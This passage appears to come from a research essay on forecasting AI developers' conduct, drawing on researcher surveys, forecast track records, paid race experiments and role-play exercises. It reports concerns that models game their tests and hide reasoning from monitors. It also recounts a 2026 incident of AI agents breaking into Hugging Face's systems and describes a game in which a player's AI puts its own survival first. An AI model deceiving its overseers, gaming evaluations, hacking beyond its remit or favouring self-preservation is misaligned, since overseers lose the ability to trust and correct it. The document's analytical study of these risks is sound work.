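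### Resignations, leaks and personal estimates

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes his claim that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Because he reportedly gave up shares to leave, his claim is strong evidence of what he believes. It is much weaker evidence of what his colleagues believe, because it is one person's impression of the people he knew.

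Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and works on alignment, supported him, putting the probability of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, called that figure "not unreasonable". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

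These people are not all estimating the same event. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, Nanda's has no deadline, and Christiano's is for a loss of control that need not kill everyone.

Company leaders had given similar figures before the alarm of 2026. The Russian outlet Holod, citing Axios in *СМИ* (2025), listed 20 percent for Musk and 10 to 25 percent for Amodei. Both kept building, but they could have been sincere. In the race models of Bueno de Mesquita and Tan, a developer can believe in a risk of that size and still race because it expects a rival to create the same danger anyway. A stated probability of doom is therefore a poor guide to behaviour unless the forecaster also knows what the speaker expects from rivals.

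On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Their worries included that training by reward teaches models to game their tests, and that the most advanced systems hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. A researcher quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* expected models smarter than their makers to "be able to trick us successfully".

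Two dozen sources can show that staff are arguing about this, but not how many are on each side. Employees who are not worried have less reason to talk to a journalist. On the other hand, anonymous sources risk their jobs without gaining any fame, and named employees may be holding back. In a 2024 letter covered by The Spokesman-Review, AI workers complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" limited what they could say about risks.

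### What surveys of researchers find

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from the research project AI Impacts, which announced its fourth round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that the project invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. They estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 percent. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

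Responses varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a result that seems to contradict this one. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In the same survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

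The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about something that is already happening. The team also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, which another 4 percent named. Neither question is neutral. Asking for the probability of extinction makes people think about extinction, and asking for a single worry leaves out any others they have. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the first kind of question because it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey for a similar reason. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the survey's questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

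Refusals to respond could bias the survey's results. In a discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. In the latest round, 51 percent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 percent. Under Christiano's assumption, the true share across the field would be about 26 percent, though those researchers would still be reporting a level of risk that other industries would not tolerate.

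The newest surveys are also the smallest. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in the French magazine Alliancy, reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the same survey, adds that 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. With 103 people, chance alone can move a figure like 40 percent by nine or ten points in either direction. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about human extinction, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their answers.

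| Survey | People | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Chance of extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 | The one thing that worries them most | 3% existential risk |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, 8% not at all |
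| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 | Chance of extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some thought nobody could know |

All four surveys mostly sampled the wrong people for forecasting developers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts found its respondents through conferences and journals where frontier companies publish less and less, so staff at those companies are probably under-represented. The surveys therefore show what the wider field thinks, while the statements from inside the companies come from their most outspoken employees. No one has published a survey of a random sample of frontier company staff.

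### Who foresaw the speed of progress

Beliefs about progress are easier to check than beliefs about danger, because many of the predicted dates have passed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who expected leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

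| What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
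| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd made his two test-score forecasts as a member of a forecasting panel. They were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests. The prediction about mathematics comes from the same AI Impacts survey as the 10 percent risk of catastrophe. It was wrong by 28 years, and Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

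Todd attributes his errors to two causes. He expected AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow halfway back to the older trend. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares another group's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The group predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. It predicted 60 percent on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6. Its only large underestimate was on a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 points too low. The group's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the forecast for a year later by Todd, an optimist on his own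 panel. Whether forecasters appear to have underestimated the speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on which forecasters one picks.

There are also reasons to discount the good record of company leaders somewhat. They see unreleased models months before anyone else, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones, which helps their predictions come true. Their predictions also tend to be less precise than the questions put to a panel, so a generous scorer can count more of them as correct. Some of their staff were as surprised as outsiders. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace had been "a shock".

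### Does being right about speed mean being right about danger?

Company leaders were right about the speed of AI progress when academics were wrong, but that is not enough reason to believe their warnings as well. Hanania makes a related point in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He grants that those who predicted very fast improvement were right, but says that predicting a transformed world is a separate claim, and that large effects on growth and jobs have yet to appear. Todd's results fit this, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

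Developers' third claim, about the risk of catastrophe, is harder to check than the other two. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent over a decade, spread evenly, expects about a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in any given year. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent expects about a 99.99 percent chance. If an observer began by thinking the two estimates equally credible, a year without catastrophe would move the odds only from 50–50 to 49.7–50.3, slightly favoring the lower estimate. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of a hundred for a decade without finding out, whereas those who forecast the speed of AI progress get corrected every few months, as Todd was.

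Faster progress still adds to the danger in one way, by leaving less time to make AI safe before it reaches dangerous levels. A researcher who thought the risk was low because advanced AI was 30 years off now has a reason to raise that estimate. The AI Impacts results are at least consistent with this. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042, while the median risk estimate doubled. But the two rounds had different respondents, and the dates vary widely with the question asked. The median answer was 2098 when the project asked about full automation of every occupation.

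A researcher whose optimism never depended on long timelines has no reason to abandon it when timelines shorten. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes his view that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will control what people read and hear. Faster progress would, if anything, make that danger worse.

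Being close to the technology is not a clear advantage either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research predicting that those nearest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step away, and they advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, goes further in Prospect and calls the extinction scenario a "future fantasy" that distracts regulators from the power companies already have. That may be good advice about priorities, but it is not a reason to think the probability of extinction is low, and after 2026 it is hard to call AI systems that act against their developers' intentions a fantasy.

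### Whether a warning incident changes minds

People worried about AI have long disagreed about whether a warning incident would make developers more careful. Optimists expect a real event to persuade people who dismiss arguments as speculation. Rival developers would also all see it at once, and each would know that the others had. In a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, that alone could make pacing possible. Pessimists reply that a developer will treat the incident as a fault to repair and then carry on, because it still has rivals. Tan's model supports the pessimists, unless governments respond or the developer comes to expect its rivals to stop.

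How much an incident should change someone's view depends on how much more likely the incident is if that view is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers will be unable to control advanced AI, and that an incident is twice as likely if they will be unable to as if they will be able to. After the incident, the person's estimate should rise to about 18 percent. If the person thinks the incident is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

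The argument got its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Lawmakers, commentators and AI company leaders cited the breach as a reason for action. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called this and similar incidents "a warning shot to us all". Fist and Khan used it as evidence that companies already struggle to control new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it "should update your perspective". Amodei named it in his September call for pacing, and OpenAI cited it when it temporarily slowed the scaling of its models.

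The writer Jasmine Sun explained on the podcast ChinaTalk why the incident persuaded journalists she knew. They had thought of rogue AI as a prediction, or as something that happened only in artificial tests. This time a well-known company had suffered a real attack, and the blame lay with a developer that could not control its own agents rather than with a terrorist or criminal. The host, Jordan Schneider, thought it helped that the story resembled forty years of films, and that a chemical leak would not have had the same effect.

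Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, was on the same programme and was much less impressed. He was not surprised that many copies of a persistent model hacked after being told to hack and stripped of their safeguards. He expected more such incidents and thought them bad, but called the step from there to human extinction "a very, very big jump". This is the case in which the evidence is equally likely either way, and Lambert's response is reasonable given what he already expected. President Trump called the push to slow down a conspiracy.

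Inside the companies, the breach may have mattered less than it did outside. *Pacing the Frontier* does not base its argument on any incident, and most signatories had joined by the end of its first day. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, thought attitudes among the laboratory staff he knew had begun to shift in June, as they saw what new models could do in internal tests. Business Standard reports that on 6 September, when Pachocki raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, he cited internal results that gave him a "strong expectation" of continued progress into recursive self-improvement. Amodei gave both the breach and the acceleration as reasons for changing his mind, so we cannot tell from his case how much either would have influenced him alone.

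Surveys cannot separate them either. The AI Impacts respondents answered 19 months before the breach, and Cybernews ran its survey after both the breach and Coxon's resignation, with no earlier round for comparison. The case does show that a warning incident can change what leaders say within weeks, which some pessimists doubted. But the leaders had other reasons for alarm at the time, and the pessimists' main prediction was about what developers would do.

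### Audiences and self-selection

Public statements about the dangers of AI have several audiences. TVW describes critics who suspect that talk of doomsday leads to rules that favour large companies over small ones. Recruits may prefer an employer that takes the danger seriously, and Amodei has said this of Anthropic's recruits. Investors may infer that a product that could end the world must be very powerful. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that, for the first time in history, "intelligence is something humans can build". The National's *Bubble or not, here are five predictions for what AI will really deliver* (2026) advises readers to scrutinise such claims from a company that sought a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

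Alarm is not always good for business, because a company earns nothing from customers on a model that is too dangerous to release. On the day Axios published its report on employees' fears, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in premarket trading. The drop is weak evidence, since investors had other news to react to that morning. Still, the episode makes it harder to explain all warnings as marketing, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to tell them that its own staff doubted it could sell its best models.

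A forecaster can give more weight to statements that harm the speaker's interests, such as Coxon's, and to private statements that later become public. Neither precaution corrects for self-selection, which shapes the views of staff as well as founders. Self-selection can also shift the average opinion inside a company without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of a company's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent and the other 80 put it at 5 percent, the average is 12 percent. If half of the more worried group resign, the average falls to about 9 percent. Hiring can raise it again if the company's reputation for caution attracts new staff.

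## Experiments and role-playing exercises

A forecaster can study developers indirectly by putting other people in a similar position and watching what they do. Some experimenters pay volunteers small sums to play a simplified race. Other researchers run role-playing exercises, in which people act as companies, governments or AI systems and a facilitator decides the results. The best evidence that role-playing can predict anything comes from disputes unrelated to AI.

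### Acting out real disputes

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a competitor, wanted to know how the three would behave, so it had its executives role-play the new companies' managers. The executives ignored the result because it was so far from what they expected. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what would happen, "as we were to find out to our cost", and that game theory had been "no help at all".

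Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compares three groups' forecasts of decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some students and a group of game theorists read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Other students each took on a role, such as union negotiator or finance director, and argued with the other characters until their group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. Role-playing groups matched the real decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for game theorists and 28 percent for students who only read the description. Guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time.

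Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better at forecasting other kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts, chosen to resemble ones that game theorists had tried to forecast in their published work. He also dropped one of the original six, a drug company's decision about one of its products, because the consumers on the other side took no part in it. That was the only conflict that game theorists had forecast more accurately than the role-players, by 84 percent to 76 percent. The next table gives the share of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

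| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
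| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Before hearing the result, 77 academics, students, managers and others had expected game theorists to do better, with forecasts that were right half the time, compared with 40 percent for student role-players.

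A single role-play was still wrong in 38 percent of cases, so it would be a poor basis for an important decision. Repeating the role-play with several groups and taking the most common outcome was more accurate. That outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. In the remaining conflict, the artists' protest, 13 of the 14 groups reached the real decision or something close to it.

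Of these cases, the steel company is the closest to a choice inside an AI developer. Green based it on a British Steel decision in which the managers had conflicting interests. Groups of ten students played the committee making the decision. The company had bought two new plants, and 59 percent of the groups did the same, whereas most of the game theorists expected it to buy none. Formal models of AI races usually treat a company as a single decision-maker, so a method that can account for disagreements within one would be valuable. How Green assigned the roles seemed to matter little. In eight groups he gave the leading parts to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, and in the other nine he assigned every role at random. Five groups of each kind predicted the decision correctly.

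### Objections to the comparison

Green tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. He found no evidence that they built formal models, and in the first study they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, including reading time. He asked students of game theory to rate the experts' explanations, and they gave an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying the theory. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones. A carefully built model might have done best, though the experts were free to build one and knew that Green would publish their names.

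*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, reports two other objections. George Wright thinks game theory forecasts general market behaviour better than one-off conflicts. A critic named Bolton argues that role-play depends on game theory, because someone needs it to design the role-play. Green's descriptions came from informed observers rather than game theorists, so the dependence can't be very strict. But somebody still had to decide who the parties were and what they wanted, which is easy enough for a nurses' strike but much harder for a crisis over an AI system that nobody has built.

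In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong (a different Armstrong from the co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*) argues that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, and that its apparent advantage over untrained judgement might not be real. The second study supports him, since both methods averaged 31 percent. Armstrong was not a neutral critic, however, because Green had taken the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work.

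The most serious problem for AI forecasting is that the players chose from a short list of decisions that included the right answer. In most cases, Green and his colleagues had compiled the list after the conflict was over. The players also knew roughly how strikes and takeovers work. Someone playing the head of an AI company during a takeoff has neither advantage. Green's results are a good reason to prefer acting out a negotiation to just thinking about it, but the 62 percent accuracy rate does not apply to exercises about AI.

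### A paid race between two people

The outcome of a role-played AI race cannot be checked against a real one, because no AI race has finished. Experimenters can still observe how people behave when speed is rewarded and carelessness is risky. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played for real money in a game based on Han's earlier evolutionary model.

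Each participant ran a company and played online against one other person. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

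Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that chance.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, but the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

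The next table shows how surprising the first failure is. Its middle columns give each player's average earnings in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice throughout. These figures follow from the rules. The last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
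| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

At 10 percent, players hardly face a dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 90 percent, two reckless players lose almost everything they could have earned, yet participants were exactly as reckless as they were at 60 percent.

The higher figure for the 10 percent group is less reliable than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing that people were not behaving as their first model predicted. In that group, 69 percent of people were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other personal characteristics.

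### A rival's last move

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Their findings are therefore hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about twice as high, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it between 65 and 70 percent of the time. This resembles the reciprocity in Han's earlier model, but part of it may come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

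The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was barely significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). The tendency disappeared or slightly reversed after a player's own Unsafe move. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. All these factors together leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained, so someone who knew the whole history of a race would still often be wrong about the next move.

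The researchers attribute the effect of position to a fear of falling behind, but under the game's rules, a player who is behind has a simpler reason to take risks. Losers never suffer setbacks, so choosing Unsafe gives that player a higher payoff in every round and can hurt them only if they catch up. A real developer in second place would not be exempt from the consequences if its system escaped its control.

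The size of the prize also encourages a small amount of recklessness. If one player chooses Safe for all nine rounds and the other chooses Unsafe just once, the second player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole 100-point prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a single Unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10 percent, so the second player earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Han's earlier model was also winner-takes-all.

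The experiment has two further limits. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group of people without one. The paper's recommendation to reduce competitive pressure may well be wise, but the experiment did not vary that pressure. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, so the experiment cannot show whether people ignore the harm they impose on others. This hazard externality is central to most models of AI races.

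To interpret their results, the researchers built a new evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. Opening with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 percent, and opening with Safe and then copying does best at 90 percent. Earlier models of AI races often left out the strategy of opening with Unsafe and then copying. Modellers would do well to include it, because it plausibly describes a company that wants to lead but would accept a truce. The model fits the human data best, though, when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, which is another sign that people's choices were noisy.

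### Language models play the same race

Human participants are slow and cost money, so researchers have started to use language models in their place. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the race with the same rules and payoffs. They also ran races with three to five players, and told some models what kind of executive they were playing, such as one who avoids risk or one who believes that rivals do better through mutual restraint.

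Before interpreting any choices, the team checked whether the models understood the game. The models could often recall the rules but were much worse at keeping track of the race and working out expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic could change its later choices, and so could relabeling the two options without changing the game. If a model's choice depends on the labels, it is weak evidence of how a company would weigh speed against safety, although people can be sensitive to wording too.

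The models differed from people mainly in being more extreme and less varied. Two models with a similar overall share of Unsafe choices could also respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's behaviour and to their position in the race. Adding competitors did not shift all the models' choices in the same direction. A hundred runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people, and the choice of model could determine the result. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested. Newer models may track the game more accurately, but that would not make them behave like people.

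### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises about AI are more realistic than these experiments, but their rules are less simple. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed from 2017 onwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

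Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games have 8 to 12 players. Each turn represents two years. During a turn, a team writes down up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort between projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their moves without seeing what the others are doing, and can keep those moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget, its scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often dice rolls.

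"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree and would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everyone loses.

The facilitators agreed on a dozen recurring patterns. Some come from the players' decisions, some largely from the rules, and most from both.

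| Pattern | What players chose | What the designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race when research is public | To put research into capability and leave safety until late | Victory conditions and a fixed tree with the prize at the top |
| Governments react too late | To work on problems from the previous generation of AI | Two policy actions per turn, and companies that pull ahead unless governments act early |
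| China takes over its companies more easily | To attempt a takeover, usually near the end | Extra checks on American attempts, standing for Congress or the courts |
| American elections disrupt agreements | How to portray the new president | An election every two turns, settled by dice |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | To attack | Military and cyber scores, and dice to decide success |
| Teams break agreements to slow down | To cheat | In some games, a secret question from the facilitator about whether to comply |

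The rules alone would produce much of the second and third patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated or planned for new systems. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and were dismayed when the real pace turned out to be closer to the game's than to their own forecasts. The designers set the game's pace, so the players' decisions had no part in its relative accuracy.

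The attacks and the cheating are more useful to a forecaster, because the teams could have acted differently. In "quite a few" games, the side that was about to lose launched an attack to stop the leader from deploying its system. Katzke and Futerman derived this danger by argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, and in these games people playing governments created it on their own. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. Asking each team in secret whether it wants to cheat does suggest the idea to players, but a real government would consider cheating without being asked.

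No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players worked on AI risk or were training to, so one would expect them to be unusually willing to wait. They had also spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. If the 43 games were independent trials, seeing no delays would make a true rate of delay above about 7 percent unlikely.

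The games were not independent, and the way they end distorts the choice to deploy. Deployment usually comes on the last turn, when a team can no longer benefit from waiting. A team that deploys risks a bad dice roll, but the game then ends. Real developers expect to be in business the next year, and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on that expectation. The result is decent evidence that people who care about safety will gamble when a race is about to end, but weaker evidence about what they will do in the years before.

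The facilitators also saw some games go well, usually because states coordinated early or players paused before reaching the most advanced systems. In almost every game, at least one team pushed for safety. Agreements that teams negotiated in the final turns mostly failed, because the players ran out of time to settle the details. Abraham and colleagues also doubt that states will cooperate near the end of a race, but their model omits this reason.

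Other patterns depend on how the players imagined people unlike themselves. Teams playing China tended to be consistent and serious about safety, and the games China won were often relatively safe. But all but one of the in-person games took place in Europe or the United States, and the facilitators noticed that players found Chinese roles harder. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. The results about China show what a mostly Western group interested in AI thinks a Chinese official would do, which is not the same as a forecast of Chinese policy.

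### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise based on the timeline of its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems improve themselves and surpass people by the end of 2027. The AI researcher Steven Adler has described a session he took part in, where about a dozen people around a table played characters including the US president, the president's chief of staff and one person standing in for the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. A member of the AI Futures team facilitated.

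Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The roll gave him a system that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The designers used dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. A different roll could have given the AI human values, and the same dozen people would then have faced a different kind of crisis, however skilled or wise they were.

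The rate of progress was also fixed. The exercise can therefore suggest how officials and executives might react if AI advances as fast as the scenario assumes and turns out to have particular values, but it provides no evidence about whether either will happen. Players can learn what such a crisis could be like, which is useful preparation, but being shaken by the exercise gives them no more reason to expect one.

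Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans when playing the AI were probably worse than anything such a system would devise. Choosing a different player would not solve this problem. Green's students could play a finance director well enough because they are human too, with much the same fears and loyalties. There is no evidence that a person can do the same for a system that thinks faster and better than anyone in the room. The human characters' decisions in these exercises therefore deserve more weight than the AI's, though they are still responses to an opponent that is too weak.

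### Stakes, players and repetition

The stakes in these experiments and exercises are tiny compared with those they represent. The prize for winning the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment was worth £2, and players in the exercises lose nothing in real life if they start a war. People may therefore gamble more freely than they would if the catastrophe were real. Role-playing can still work with low stakes. Some of Green's students got about ten US dollars for taking part and others got nothing, and they still predicted strikes and takeovers. But students can imagine fairly well what a union negotiator stands to lose, and it is much harder to imagine deciding whether to risk everyone's life.

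The facilitators' influence is difficult to measure. The three who ran Intelligence Rising helped design it, decided the results of players' actions, and later wrote the account of what usually happened. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They acknowledge these biases and say that their involvement may have pushed stories in particular directions. For most patterns they give no count, only words such as "often" and "usually", so a reader cannot tell whether a pattern appeared in a third of games or nearly all of them.

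Counting outcomes would not show what caused them. To learn whether inspections make an agreement last, for example, a designer would have to run the same exercise many times with inspections and many times without, keeping everything else the same. Suppose inspections raised the share of games in which the agreement held from 30 to 60 percent, a huge effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the designer would need about 42 games of each version, or about 84 in all. The three facilitators took almost four years to run about half that many.

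Using cheaper players might make it possible to repeat an exercise many times and check its results against real events. Green's students were not experts in steel, water rights or labour law, and usually ten or more groups worked from the same description of a conflict. Designers could have several groups of non-experts play out a small piece of an AI race, such as a board meeting after an alarming test result or a week of talks about inspections. They could write down their predictions first, then compare the outcomes with those of real meetings as they happen.

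## Written scenarios and how their actors compare with real ones

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future. Its writers decide everything, unlike in a role-playing exercise, where several people decide what the actors do. The best-known scenario about AI developers is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows OpenBrain, an American company the writers invented to avoid singling out a real one. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

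### From a capability to a decision

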